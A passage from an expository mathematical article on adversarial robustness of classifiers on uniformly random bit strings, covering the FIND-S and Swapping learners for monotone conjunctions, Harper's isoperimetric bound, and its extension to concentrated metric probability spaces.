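2. Draw a fixed number of random labelled examples.
3. For each example with label 1, remove from the hypothesis every variable that is 0 in that example. Ignore examples with label 0.
4. Return what is left.

Suppose the strings have five bits and the concept requires bits 1 and 3 to be 1. The positive example 10110 removes variables 2 and 5 from the hypothesis. The positive example 11100 then removes variable 4, so the hypothesis now matches the concept.

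FIND-S never removes a variable that belongs to the concept, because those variables are all 1 in every positive example. Its hypothesis therefore has no undiscovered variables, though it may still have wrong ones that it has not yet removed. It errs only by outputting 0 where the true label is 1, so its risk is at most $2^{-|c|}$.

The number of examples comes from a standard bound for learning from a finite set of hypotheses. There are $2^{100} - 1$ non-empty monotone conjunctions of 100 variables. To reach a risk of at most $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with probability at least $1 - \delta = 0.95$, it is enough to draw

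$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{0.01}\,\ln\frac{2^{100}-1}{0.05} \right\rceil = 7{,}232$$

examples. This bound holds for any distribution of inputs, but it promises only a low risk. It does not promise that the learner will find the right variables.

### The Swapping Algorithm

The other learner comes from a mathematical model of evolution. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asked which functions could evolve within a realistic number of generations if selection depends only on a hypothesis's overall performance, not on individual examples. He proved that monotone conjunctions can evolve under the uniform distribution, using mutations that add, remove or swap a variable.

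Performance here is the average of $h(x)c(x)$ when the outputs are written as 1 and −1, which equals one minus twice the risk. The version that Diochnos and colleagues used limits hypotheses to

$$q = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{3}{2\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

variables. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 8. Each generation goes as follows:

1. List the neighbours of the current hypothesis, meaning every conjunction that one addition, removal or swap can produce within the size limit.
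2. Give the swaps half of the total weight, in equal shares. Divide the other half equally among the additions, the removals and the current hypothesis.
3. Estimate the performance of each candidate on a random sample.
4. Call a candidate beneficial if its estimate beats that of the current hypothesis by more than a tolerance of $2^{-2q}$, and neutral if the two are within the tolerance.
5. If there are beneficial candidates, choose one at random in proportion to weight. Otherwise choose a neutral one, which may be the current hypothesis.

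Adding a variable that isn't in the concept can reduce a hypothesis's error. Valiant shows this with a concept of three variables and a hypothesis that always outputs 1, which is wrong on 7/8 of all strings. Adding any variable outside the concept reduces the error to 1/2, because the hypothesis now outputs 0 more often and the true label is usually 0.

In *On Evolvability*, Diochnos and Turán calculate the effect of every mutation. Adding a variable from the concept raises performance by $2^{-|h|}$, and adding a wrong one changes it by $2^{-|h|}(1 - 2^{1-u})$, where $u$ is the number of concept variables missing from the hypothesis $h$. Adding a wrong variable therefore improves performance when $u \geq 2$, has no effect when $u = 1$, and lowers performance when $u = 0$. Once no concept variables are missing, removing wrong variables improves performance, and the hypothesis shrinks to the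 concept. If the initial hypothesis is within the size limit and the performance estimates are accurate enough, the process takes at most $2q$ generations.

A concept with more than $q$ variables exceeds the limit, so the best available approximation is any $q$ of its variables, but the algorithm may not find them. Replacing a wrong variable with a correct one raises performance by $2^{2-|h|-u}$. With a hypothesis of eight variables and a concept of 20, at least 12 variables are undiscovered, so the gain is at most $2^{-18}$. This is below the tolerance of $2^{-16}$, so the algorithm treats the swap as neutral and may drift among eight-variable conjunctions without settling on the correct variables. Its risk still stays below 1%, because a conjunction of at least eight variables and one of at least nine disagree on less than 0.6% of strings.

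This procedure's success doesn't extend far beyond conjunctions. Valiant proved that parity functions cannot evolve under the uniform distribution. Foroughmand-Araabi, Goliaei and Golla (2026), in *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution*, proved the same for monotone DNF, the functions that output 1 when at least one of several monotone conjunctions does. No learner that relies on estimates of correlation can guarantee a 1% error for all of them with a polynomial number of queries at polynomial precision. Their result leaves open whether ordinary labelled examples would be enough. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated the evolvability model on six classes of Boolean functions and describe it as largely untested.

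### The experiment

Diochnos and colleagues ran both algorithms on strings of 100 bits, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. They tested concepts of every size from 1 to 25, as well as sizes 30, 50, 75, 99 and 100. For each size they made 500 runs, each with a new random concept and new training data. In every run they attacked the learned hypothesis on another 10,000 random strings and measured its robustness under each definition.

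FIND-S recovered the exact concept when it had one to eight variables. An eight-variable concept is true on one string in 256, so 7,232 examples include about 28 positive ones. Each positive example removes about half of the remaining wrong variables, and 28 are enough to remove them all.

Larger concepts have fewer positive examples. The expected number is about 7 for a concept of 10 variables, 1.8 for 12 and 0.2 for 15, so the hypothesis that FIND-S returns should have about 13, 48 and 91 variables on average, respectively. Diochnos and colleagues found that for concepts of 20 or more variables, FIND-S almost always returned its initial conjunction of all 100. Its average error was still below one in ten thousand for all concept sizes from 14 to 99.

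The table gives the robustness that the formulas imply for typical learned hypotheses, rounded to the nearest flip. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance values are the same after rounding.

| Concept size | FIND-S, error region | FIND-S, other two | Swapping, error region | Swapping, other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | infinite | 4 | infinite | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
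| 99 | 50 | 50 | 4 | 4 |

The measured averages followed this pattern. For FIND-S on concepts of 20 to 99 variables, error-region robustness was about half the size of the concept, while the values under the other two definitions were nearly equal, at about half the size of the hypothesis. At size 100, the initial hypothesis was the concept itself, so error-region robustness was infinite, while the other two definitions still gave about 50.

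The Swapping Algorithm produced much smaller differences, because its hypothesis is never longer than the concept when it reaches a solution. Diochnos and colleagues observed a slight gap for concepts of 9 to 19 variables, which the exact formula accounts for at the lower end of that range. If the algorithm finds eight of a concept's nine variables, error-region robustness is $8/2 + 1/2 = 4.5$ flips, compared with about 4.0 under the other definitions.

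Diochnos and colleagues conclude that FIND-S produces hypotheses at least as robust as the Swapping Algorithm's, and usually much more robust. The Swapping Algorithm's size limit explains most of the difference. A hypothesis of eight variables cannot have an error-region robustness above 4.5 unless it is perfect. It also has a higher risk, about 0.4% for a concept of 20 variables, compared with one in a million for FIND-S.

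### A concept with 20 variables

The 20-variable case explains the gap between 10 and 50 flips. The concept outputs 1 on one string in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million, so a training set of 7,232 examples contains no positive example in more than 99% of runs. FIND-S then removes no variables and returns the conjunction of all 100, which outputs 1 only on the string of all 1s.

This hypothesis has 20 shared variables, 80 wrong ones and none undiscovered. Its risk is $2^{-20} - 2^{-100}$, so a test on 10,000 random strings would reveal an error only about once in a hundred attempts. The formula gives an error-region robustness of $20/2 + 2^{-80}$, or about ten flips.

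A typical random string has ten zeros among the concept's 20 variables and 40 among the other 80. Its true label is 0, and the hypothesis correctly outputs 0. The adversary changes the ten zeros among the concept's variables to 1s. The true label is now 1, but the hypothesis still outputs 0 because 40 of its variables are still 0, so the altered string is in the error region.

To succeed under the prediction-change definition, the adversary would have to make the hypothesis output 1 by changing all 50 or so zeros in the string. The corrupted-instance definition requires the same, since the original label was 0.

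| Budget $r$ | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 2.1% | below $10^{-12}$ | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 58.8% | below $10^{-12}$ | 0.0001% |
| 15 | 99.4% | below $10^{-12}$ | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 100% | 54.0% | 54.0% |

With a budget of 15, the adversary succeeds on nearly every string under one definition and on almost none under the others. Diochnos and colleagues cite such gaps as a reason to prefer the error-region definition, since the others don't guarantee that the altered string is misclassified. In this example, a robustness of 50 mainly reflects how rarely the hypothesis outputs 1.

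However, the ten-flip figure also measures little about the hypothesis. It is the average distance from a random string to one that the concept labels 1, so any hypothesis that almost always outputs 0 would have the same figure. If only label-preserving perturbations counted, as Suggala and colleagues propose, the adversary could succeed only from the string of all 1s, which has probability $2^{-100}$. The experiment thus shows that the choice of definition can change the robustness of a learned, highly accurate hypothesis fivefold, but not which definition is right, because the disputed label changes cause the whole difference.

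The example also depends on positive examples being extremely rare. In *On the Evolution of Monotone Conjunctions*, Diochnos extended the Swapping Algorithm to strings whose bits are 1 with a probability other than one half. If that probability were 0.9, a concept of 20 variables would output 1 on about 12% of strings, and FIND-S would see roughly 880 positive examples and almost certainly recover the concept. The error-region definition, which made FIND-S look most fragile on uniform bits, would then make it look most robust, with infinite robustness compared with about 2.1 flips under the other two definitions.

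## The bound for every classifier on uniformly random bit strings

If a monotone conjunction errs on at least 1% of random strings, a random string is on average at most four bit flips away from a mistake, however long the strings are. Other kinds of hypothesis can do much better, and Diochnos and colleagues derived a limit on how much better. Their bound covers every hypothesis and every concept on uniformly random bit strings. It depends only on the risk $\mu$ and the string length $n$, not on the number of labels or how the hypothesis and concept are computed.

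Adversarial risk is the measure of the expanded error region, so the bound uses a result in combinatorics about which sets of $n$-bit strings of a given size grow least when expanded.

### Harper's inequality

A Hamming ball is the set of all strings within a given distance of some centre. If the centre is the string of all 0s, the cube can be sorted into layers, where layer $i$ holds the $\binom{n}{i}$ strings with exactly $i$ ones. The ball of radius 2 consists of layers 0, 1 and 2, and a one-flip expansion adds layer 3.

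Harper proved in 1966 that expanding a set by one flip adds at least as many strings as expanding a Hamming ball of the same size. Most sizes fall between those of two balls, so the general version of the theorem lists all the strings layer by layer, with a fixed order inside each layer. Among all sets of $m$ strings, the first $m$ on this list grow least. This set is a ball plus, usually, part of the next layer. Keevash and Long (2018) state the general version in full in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube*.

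Suppose such a set fills layers 0 to $k-1$ and a share $\lambda$ of layer $k$. Its expansion includes the rest of layer $k$ and some of layer $k+1$. Each string in layer $k$ has $n-k$ neighbours in the layer above, and each string in layer $k+1$ has $k+1$ neighbours in the layer below. So $s$ strings in layer $k$ have at least $s(n-k)/(k+1)$ neighbours above them. Layer $k+1$ is exactly $(n-k)/(k+1)$ times the size of layer $k$, so the expansion covers at least a share $\lambda$ of it. Przykucki and Roberts (2018), in *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube*, bound neighbourhoods with the LYM inequality, a standard result based on this kind of count.

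Write

$$\beta(k,\lambda) = 2^{-n}\left(\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i} + \lambda\binom{n}{k}\right)$$

for the measure of $k$ full layers and a share $\lambda$ of the next, with $0 \le \lambda < 1$. Harper's theorem and the count together say that a set of measure $\beta(k,\lambda)$ has a one-flip expansion of measure at least $\beta(k+1,\lambda)$.

Diochnos and colleagues derive the same inequality from a version Nigmatullin published in 1967, which concerns the number of strings in a set that have a neighbour outside it. They apply it to the expanded set. All neighbours of a string in the original set are in the expanded set, so any string with a neighbour outside the expanded set must have been added by the expansion.

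### The proof, one flip at a time

Let the risk be $\mu > 0$, and choose $k$ and $\lambda$ so that $\mu = \beta(k,\lambda)$. Theorem 4.7 of Diochnos and colleagues states that, for every budget $r$,

$$\text{AdvRisk}_r(h,c) \ge \beta(k+r,\lambda),$$

until the ball fills the cube and the risk is 1.

The proof applies the one-flip inequality $r$ times. The error region $E$ has measure $\beta(k,\lambda)$, so its one-flip expansion $E_1$ has measure at least $\beta(k+1,\lambda)$. Expanding $E_1$ by one flip gives $E_2$, because a string two flips from $E$ is one flip from some string at distance 1. If $E_1$ is larger than its lower bound, the lower bound for $E_2$ is at least as high, since $\beta$ only increases as the layers fill up. So $E_2$ has measure at least $\beta(k+2,\lambda)$, and repeating the step shows that $E_r$, the expansion of $E$ by $r$ flips, has measure at least $\beta(k+r,\lambda)$.

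In the earlier three-bit example, the bound equals the true adversarial risk. An error region of one string fills layer 0, so the theorem guarantees risks of 4/8, 7/8 and 1 at budgets of one, two and three flips. The bound is slightly loose for an error region of two strings. Two strings are the same size as layer 0 plus a third of layer 1, so the theorem guarantees $(1 + 3 + 1)/8 = 5/8$ after one flip, but even the most compact pair, such as 110 and 111, expands to 6/8.

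### From ball sizes to a number of flips

To turn the theorem into a budget, let $S$ be the number of 1s in a random string. It has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$. The measure $\beta(k,\lambda)$ lies between $\Pr[S < k]$ and $\Pr[S \le k]$, so what remains is to estimate the tails of $S$. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every $n$, gives

$$\Pr\left[S \le \tfrac{n}{2} - t\right] \le e^{-2t^2/n},$$

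and the same bound for $S \ge n/2 + t$.

The first step is to find how far the starting ball can be from the middle layer. Since $\mu < \Pr[S \le k]$, Hoeffding's inequality with $t = n/2 - k$ yields

$$k > \frac{n}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu)}{2}}.$$

(If $k$ is above $n/2$, this holds anyway.) After $r$ flips, the share of strings still out of reach is at most $\Pr[S \ge k + r]$. Hoeffding's inequality makes that at most $1-\mu'$ once $k+r$ is at least $\sqrt{n\ln(1/(1-\mu'))/2}$ above the middle. Adding the two distances gives a budget that takes any hypothesis from a risk of $\mu \le 1/2$ to an adversarial risk of at least $\mu' \ge 1/2$:

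$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu)}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/(1-\mu'))}{2}},$$

rounded up to a whole number. When the target is exactly one half, the first term is enough on its own. By symmetry, a ball that has passed the middle layer holds at least half of all strings.

For large $n$, the central limit theorem replaces Hoeffding's inequality and gives a smaller answer. The distribution of $S$ approaches a normal curve, so a ball with measure $\mu$ has a radius of about $n/2 + \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\sqrt{n}/2$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The adversary has to cover the difference between two such radii:

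$$r \approx \sqrt{n}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{2}.$$

The normal distribution also appears here for a geometric reason. *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* (Jiang and Yehudayoff, 2018) describes Harper's theorem as a discrete analogue of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in which half-spaces have the smallest boundary. A Hamming ball around the string of all 0s is likewise the part of the cube on one side of a plane, because it consists of the strings whose bits sum to at most some threshold.

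The next table gives the constants for a hypothesis with an initial error of 1%. The last column gives the range from the exact theorem's value to the Hoeffding formula's value.

| Goal | Valid for all $n$ | Large $n$ | Flips at $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the error to 50% | $1.52\sqrt{n}$ | $1.17\sqrt{n}$ | 117 to 152 |
| Raise the error to 99% | $3.04\sqrt{n}$ | $2.34\sqrt{n}$ | 233 to 304 |

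Diochnos and colleagues round these constants up from limits of about 1.163 and 2.326. At $n = 10{,}000$, the large-$n$ formula gives 116.3 flips for an error of 50%. Their direct calculations with exact ball sizes at $n = 1{,}000$, $10{,}000$ and $100{,}000$ all give about $1.17\sqrt{n}$, so strings needn't be very long for the limit to apply.

The budget depends only weakly on the starting error. At $n = 10{,}000$, cutting the error by a factor of ten thousand, from 1% to one in a million, raises the large-$n$ budget for reaching 50% adversarial risk only from about 116 flips to about 238. Under the Hoeffding formula, keeping the adversarial risk below one half when the adversary may flip 5% of the 10,000 bits requires an initial error below $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

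### The average distance to an error

Robustness is the sum over all budgets of one minus the adversarial risk, so the theorem also limits robustness:

$$\text{Rob}(h,c) \le \sum_{r \ge 0}\big(1 - \beta(k+r,\lambda)\big).$$

For $\mu \le 1/2$, Diochnos and colleagues simplify this to

$$\text{Rob}(h,c) \le \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu)}{2}} + \mu\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}},$$

and for large $n$ to

$$\text{Rob}(h,c) \le -\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{2}\sqrt{n} + \mu\sqrt{\frac{\pi n}{8}}.$$

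The minus sign in the last formula is missing from their Corollary 4.12. Since $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative for small $\mu$, the printed version would give a negative average distance at a risk of 1%. Their numerical example uses the right sign and puts the average at no more than $1.17\sqrt{n}$ flips for large $n$, compared with $1.53\sqrt{n}$ from the formula that holds for all $n$. An adversary who can flip more bits in some inputs than in others can therefore make a hypothesis with 1% error wrong on every input, and the average number of flips is close to the fixed limit per input that makes it wrong on half of them.

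The second term in the all-$n$ bound turns out to be unnecessary. *A strong converse for stabilizer codes over Pauli channels* (2026), a paper on quantum error correction, proves a lemma that implies

$$\text{Rob}(h,c) \le \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu)}{2}}$$

for every $n$ and every $\mu > 0$. The proof takes a few lines and does not use Harper's theorem. Let $D$ be the distance from a random string to the error region, and $m$ its average. Flipping one bit changes $D$ by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality says that a function of $n$ independent bits with this property falls $t$ or more below its average with probability at most $e^{-2t^2/n}$. On the error region $D$ is 0, which is $m$ below the average, so $\mu \le e^{-2m^2/n}$. Solving for $m$ gives the bound.

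The same idea leads to the budget with two square roots. Posobin and Shen (2018), in *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension*, prove that for any two sets $A$ and $B$ of strings, some member of $A$ lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu(A))}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu(B))}{2}}$$

flips of some member of $B$. Let $A$ be the error region and $B$ the set of strings that the adversary still cannot bring into it with $r$ flips. Every member of $B$ is more than $r$ flips from $A$, so $B$ must be small once $r$ is large. Information theorists call this result the blowing-up lemma. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) derives the same two terms by another method, for any distribution with independent coordinates.

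Harper's theorem still gives better constants for the cube. To raise the error from 1% to 50%, the two-term formula from McDiarmid's inequality requires $2.11\sqrt{n}$ flips, because that argument does not locate the point at which half of the strings are within reach. The ball-size argument based on Harper's theorem requires $1.52\sqrt{n}$.

### Error regions that meet the bound and regions that do not

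The bound can't be improved, because a Hamming ball attains it. Suppose the concept outputs 1 on every string of 10,000 bits, and the hypothesis outputs 0 on strings with at most 4,883 ones and 1 on all others. The hypothesis errs on about 1% of strings. A typical string has about 5,000 ones, so the adversary has to turn roughly 117 of them into 0s to cause an error. It doesn't matter which ones the adversary changes, because the hypothesis depends only on how many there are.

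Other regions of about the same size are much easier to reach. The table compares four of them at $n = 10{,}000$.

| Error region | Risk | Flips to reach 50% error | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4,883 ones | 1.0% | 117 | 117 |
| Exactly 5,000 ones | 0.8% | 34 | 40 |
| Seven given bits all equal to 1 | 0.8% | 3 | 3.5 |
| A random 1% of all strings | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |

The second region arises from an ordinary mistake, a threshold that is off by one. If the concept outputs 1 on strings with at least 5,000 ones and the hypothesis requires at least 5,001, the two disagree only on strings with exactly 5,000. The hypothesis is almost right, but its errors lie in the middle layer, which is close to most of the cube.

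If the misclassified strings are a random 1% of all strings of length 10,000, one flip is enough to reach an error from almost any string. Each string has 10,000 neighbours, and the probability that neither it nor any neighbour is misclassified is $0.99^{10{,}001}$, which is below $10^{-43}$. At $n = 100$ the probability is $0.99^{101}$, or about 36%, so one flip raises the error from 1% to about 64%, while the theorem guarantees only 1.7%. Errors can also be spread out deliberately. A perfect Hamming code of length 127, a set designed for correcting transmission errors, contains one string in 128, and every other string is exactly one flip from a member.

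Seven fixed bits form a region of the kind that the conjunctions of the previous section produced, where the average distance is half the number of fixed bits, whatever $n$ is. In the FIND-S example with a concept of 20 variables and strings of 100 bits, the risk was about $2^{-20}$ and the average distance about ten flips. The general bound allows

$$\sqrt{\frac{100 \cdot 20\ln 2}{2}} \approx 26.3$$

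flips at that risk, or 23.9 if one sums the exact ball sizes. A Hamming ball of that measure contains the strings with at most 26 ones and a few of those with 27, so a typical string with 50 ones is about 24 flips away. The conjunction's error region is closer because the adversary can ignore 80 of the 100 bits.

Keevash and Long show that, among regions the same size as a Hamming ball, only Hamming balls have the smallest possible one-flip expansion, and any region close enough to this minimum must nearly coincide with a ball. At other sizes, several different regions can attain the minimum. *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (2018) shows that if a region and its complement both grow as little as possible at every budget, the region lies between two balls with the same centre and radii that differ by 2.

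"Close enough" is a strict condition, though. In an example from Keevash and Long, $n$ is odd and the set contains every string with a majority of 1s among its first $n-2$ bits. This set ignores two bits, yet one flip adds only $1 + 1/n$ times the minimum number of strings. A learned hypothesis could therefore be almost as robust as the bound permits even if its error region isn't a Hamming ball. But its errors would have to depend on nearly all the bits, with each contributing a little, and neither FIND-S nor the Swapping Algorithm produces such errors.

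### Whether √n flips are a small change

The share of bits the adversary needs to flip shrinks as strings get longer. Raising the error from 1% to 50% takes 12 flips at $n = 100$, which is 12% of the bits. It takes 117 at $n = 10{,}000$, or 1.2%, and about 1,160 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, or 0.12%. Two unrelated random strings differ in about half of their bits, so the altered string remains far closer to the original than to almost any other string in the cube. But the number of flips needed grows with $n$, so the theorem guarantees a smaller increase in error on longer strings when the adversary is limited to a fixed number of changes, such as ten words in a document of any length. At $n = 10{,}000$, ten flips are only guaranteed to raise the error from 1% to 1.7%.

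The increase in error comes entirely from the adversary's choice of which bits to flip. Flipping 117 randomly chosen bits of a uniformly random string produces another uniformly random string, so the error stays at exactly 1%, whatever the error region looks like.

A more serious problem is that $\sqrt{n}$ flips may change the true label. Harper's inequality applies to any set of strings, including all those with a given true label. Suppose there are two labels and each covers half of the cube. At budget $r$, the expansion of either half has measure at least about $\Phi(2r/\sqrt{n})$, so the adversary can change the true label of at least a fraction $2\Phi(2r/\sqrt{n}) - 1$ of all strings. The table compares this fraction with the guaranteed error, again for $n = 10{,}000$ and an initial error of 1%.

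| Budget $r$ | Guaranteed adversarial risk | Strings whose true label can change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% | at least 16% |
| 50 | 9.2% | at least 68% |
| 100 | 37% | at least 95% |
| 117 | 50% | at least 98% |
| 200 | 95% | at least 99.9% |

For every concept with two equally common labels, an adversary allowed enough flips for the theorem to guarantee an error of 9% can also change the true label of most strings. The majority vote discussed earlier, where about 95% of strings lie within 100 flips of a different label, is close to the most stable of these concepts. Concepts with one rare label can be more stable, and the label never changes under a constant concept.

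A successful attack does not always change the true label. The ball of strings with at most 4,883 ones can be the error region in two different cases. In the example above, the concept always outputs 1 and the hypothesis wrongly outputs 0 on the ball. The true label never changes there, so all 117 flips lead from a correct answer to a mistake on an input with the same label. If the concept instead outputs 0 on the ball and 1 elsewhere, and the hypothesis always outputs 1, every new success comes from a changed true label, as with the constant hypothesis discussed earlier. The theorem gives the same number for both cases because it depends only on the size of the error region, so telling them apart requires knowing the concept.

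The result is also limited to uniformly random bits, which for images means completely random pictures, as a referee of the paper by Diochnos and colleagues noted. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits, and by the theorem, changing about 117 pixels is enough to raise a 1% error to 50% on such random images. Photographs of recognisable objects are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of photographs could be wrong on anywhere from almost none to almost all of the possible images, so the theorem gives no bound for it.

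## Extending the bound to any concentrated space

Harper's inequality covers only the uniform distribution on the Boolean cube. Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced it with a weaker property, concentration of measure, which many other spaces share. In a concentrated space, every set that holds half of the inputs lies close to nearly all the others, so a small perturbation budget can raise the adversarial risk of any hypothesis with noticeable risk to nearly 1. Mathematicians can often prove concentration without knowing which sets expand least when nearby points are added.

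### Nice classification problems

A metric probability space consists of a set of inputs, a metric $d$ and a probability distribution $\mu$. Mahloujifar and colleagues call such a space "nice" if it meets two conditions on its Borel sets, which are the sets that can be built from open sets by countable unions, intersections and complements. First, the $b$-expansion of every Borel set must be measurable, meaning that $\mu$ assigns it a probability, so that adversarial risk is well defined. Second, the average distance from the points of one Borel set to another must exist, so that robustness is well defined.

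A classification problem is nice if its space is nice and every error region is measurable. The second requirement is mild, since it holds whenever there are countably many labels and, for each label, the set of inputs that $h$ maps to it and the set that $c$ maps to it are both measurable.

Some Borel sets have expansions that are not Borel, so requiring expansions to be measurable is more than a formality. Pydi and Jog construct an example in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. They start with a known example of a Borel set $S$ in the square $[-b,b]^2$ whose projection onto the horizontal axis is not Borel. They then bend the square into half a cylinder of radius $b$ around that axis. Each point of the bent set is exactly $b$ from the axis point at the same horizontal position, and farther from every other axis point. The $b$-expansion therefore meets the axis in exactly the projection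 of $S$. If the expansion were Borel, this intersection would be Borel too, so the expansion is not Borel. This example is three-dimensional, and *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) credits Pydi and Jog with examples in every dimension above one.

One fix is to include limiting cases in the expansion, as Mahloujifar and colleagues already do. Every expansion is then closed, and therefore Borel. However, this sometimes gives the adversary slightly more than its budget. For example, if $E$ is the open interval $(0,1)$ and $b = 1/2$, the point $-1/2$ counts as within reach although every member of $E$ is more than $1/2$ away.

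Another fix keeps the budget strict and counts more sets as measurable. Pydi and Jog prove that the strict expansion of a Borel set is universally measurable, which means every probability distribution on the Borel sets extends to it in only one way. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) uses all universally measurable sets, because the expansion of a universally measurable set is also universally measurable. For Euclidean inputs whose distribution has a density, the strict and closed expansions have the same probability because they differ by a set of zero volume.

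Hypotheses with zero risk can have very different adversarial risks, because errors can occur on a set of probability zero. Suppose inputs are uniform on the cube $[0,1]^n$ and a hypothesis errs only where the first coordinate is exactly $1/2$. Its risk is zero, but an adversary with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 can reach an error from 20% of inputs. If the hypothesis errs at a single point instead, the adversary can reach that error only from a ball around the point, which in high dimension has almost no volume at that budget. The theorem below applies only when the risk is positive. One could also redefine the adversarial risk to ignore errors of measure zero. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) makes this distinction by separating the supremum over perturbations from an "essential" supremum.

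### The concentration function

The concentration function $\alpha$ measures how much of the space can stay out of reach of a large set:

$$\alpha(b) = 1 - \inf\{\mu(A_b) : \mu(A) \ge 1/2\}.$$

If a set holds at least half of the probability, expanding it by $b$ leaves at most a share $\alpha(b)$ of the probability outside. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, credits Vitali Milman with promoting the idea most vigorously, and notes that in many spaces $\alpha(b)$ becomes extremely small as $b$ grows.

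On the cube with three bits, a set of measure one half contains four strings. The most compact such set is a string and its three neighbours. One flip expands it to seven strings, so $\alpha(1) = 1/8$. Two flips expand any set of four strings to all eight, so $\alpha(2) = 0$.

Theorem 3.2 of Mahloujifar and colleagues turns a bound on $\alpha$ into a bound on adversarial risk. Let $E$ be the error region in a nice classification problem, and suppose the risk exceeds the concentration function at some budget $b_1$, so that $\mu(E) > \alpha(b_1)$. Then

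$$\text{AdvRisk}_{b_1}(h,c) > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and for every further budget $b_2$,

$$\text{AdvRisk}_{b_1+b_2}(h,c) \ge 1 - \alpha(b_2).$$

To prove the first part, suppose that $\mu(E_{b_1}) \le 1/2$. Let $S$ be the set of inputs outside $E_{b_1}$, from which the adversary cannot reach a mistake. Since $S$ has measure at least one half, the definition of $\alpha$ gives

$$\mu(S_{b_1}) \ge 1 - \alpha(b_1) > 1 - \mu(E).$$

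The measures of $S_{b_1}$ and $E$ add up to more than 1, so the sets share a point $x$. The hypothesis is wrong about $x$, and $x$ lies within $b_1$ of some $y$ in $S$. The adversary can therefore move $y$ to $x$ and cause a mistake, which contradicts the choice of $S$.

For the second part, $E_{b_1}$ has at least half of the probability, so expanding it by $b_2$ leaves at most $\alpha(b_2)$ outside. By the triangle inequality, every point in the expanded set is within $b_1 + b_2$ of $E$.

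With closed expansions, $x$ can be at distance exactly $b_1$ from $S$ even though no $y$ in $S$ is that close, a case the published proof omits. We can repair the argument by replacing $S$ with the set of points whose distance from $E$ is at least $b_1 + 1/k$, for a large enough $k$. This shows only that the adversarial risk is at least one half, but that is enough for the second part.

The three-bit example shows why the risk must strictly exceed $\alpha(b_1)$. A hypothesis that is wrong on one input has a risk of 1/8, equal to $\alpha(1)$, and one bit flip raises its error to exactly one half.

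The theorem also limits the average distance to an error. At budgets below $b_1$, at most a share $1 - \mu(E)$ of inputs is out of reach, and at a budget of $b_1 + z$ at most a share $\alpha(z)$ is. Adding these shares over all budgets gives

$$\text{Rob}(h,c) \le (1-\mu(E))\,b_1 + \int_0^\infty \alpha(z)\,dz.$$

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a more general version for an adversary who wants to raise the error only to a target level and attacks the inputs that need the smallest perturbations.

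The proof uses only the measure of $E$, so, as Mahloujifar and colleagues point out, any other undesired set of inputs could take its place. One such set is the inputs with a given true label, so the objection about changed labels carries over from bit strings. Suppose there are two labels and each covers half of the distribution. For each label, at most $\alpha(b_1)$ of the inputs are farther than $b_1$ from every input with that label. An adversary with budget $b_1$ can therefore change the true label of all but at most $2\alpha(b_1)$ of the inputs. The theorem requires $\alpha(b_1)$ to be below the initial risk. If that risk is 1%, any budget for which the theorem guarantees an adversarial risk above one half also lets the adversary change the true label of more than 98% of inputs.

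### Normal Lévy families

To get actual budgets from the theorem, one needs to know how fast $\alpha$ falls. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension $n$, with

$$\alpha_n(b) \le k_1 e^{-k_2 b^2 n}$$

for constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ that do not depend on $n$. The name refers to Paul Lévy, who in 1951 was the first to notice that spheres behave this way.

Let $\gamma$ be the share of inputs that the adversary may leave out of reach. The first part of the theorem applies once $k_1 e^{-k_2 b_1^2 n}$ is below the risk, and the second once $k_1 e^{-k_2 b_2^2 n}$ is at most $\gamma$. Solving for the two budgets and adding them shows that the adversarial risk is at least $1-\gamma$ whenever

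$$b > \frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\mu(E))} + \sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{k_2\, n}}.$$

The budget stated in Theorem 3.7 of Mahloujifar and colleagues is smaller than the one here because it puts the sum of the two logarithms under a single square root. Their proof uses the sum of two separate square roots, as here, and the Gaussian example below shows that the printed version is false.

For any fixed initial risk and target, the budget shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Lowering the initial risk helps little. Even if the risk falls with the dimension as $e^{-\sqrt{n}}$, which is below $10^{-43}$ at $n = 10{,}000$, the budget still shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$. To keep the budget from shrinking, the risk must fall exponentially in $n$.

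Mahloujifar and colleagues list these examples of normal Lévy families, each with distances scaled to a typical size of about 1:

- the unit sphere, with distance measured in a straight line or along the surface
- Gaussian vectors with Euclidean distance
- the uniform distributions on the cube $[0,1]^n$ and on the unit ball, with Euclidean distance
- rotations of $n$-dimensional space, written as matrices
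- strings with independent coordinates, under Hamming distance
- orderings of $n$ items, where the distance is the number of positions in which two orderings differ

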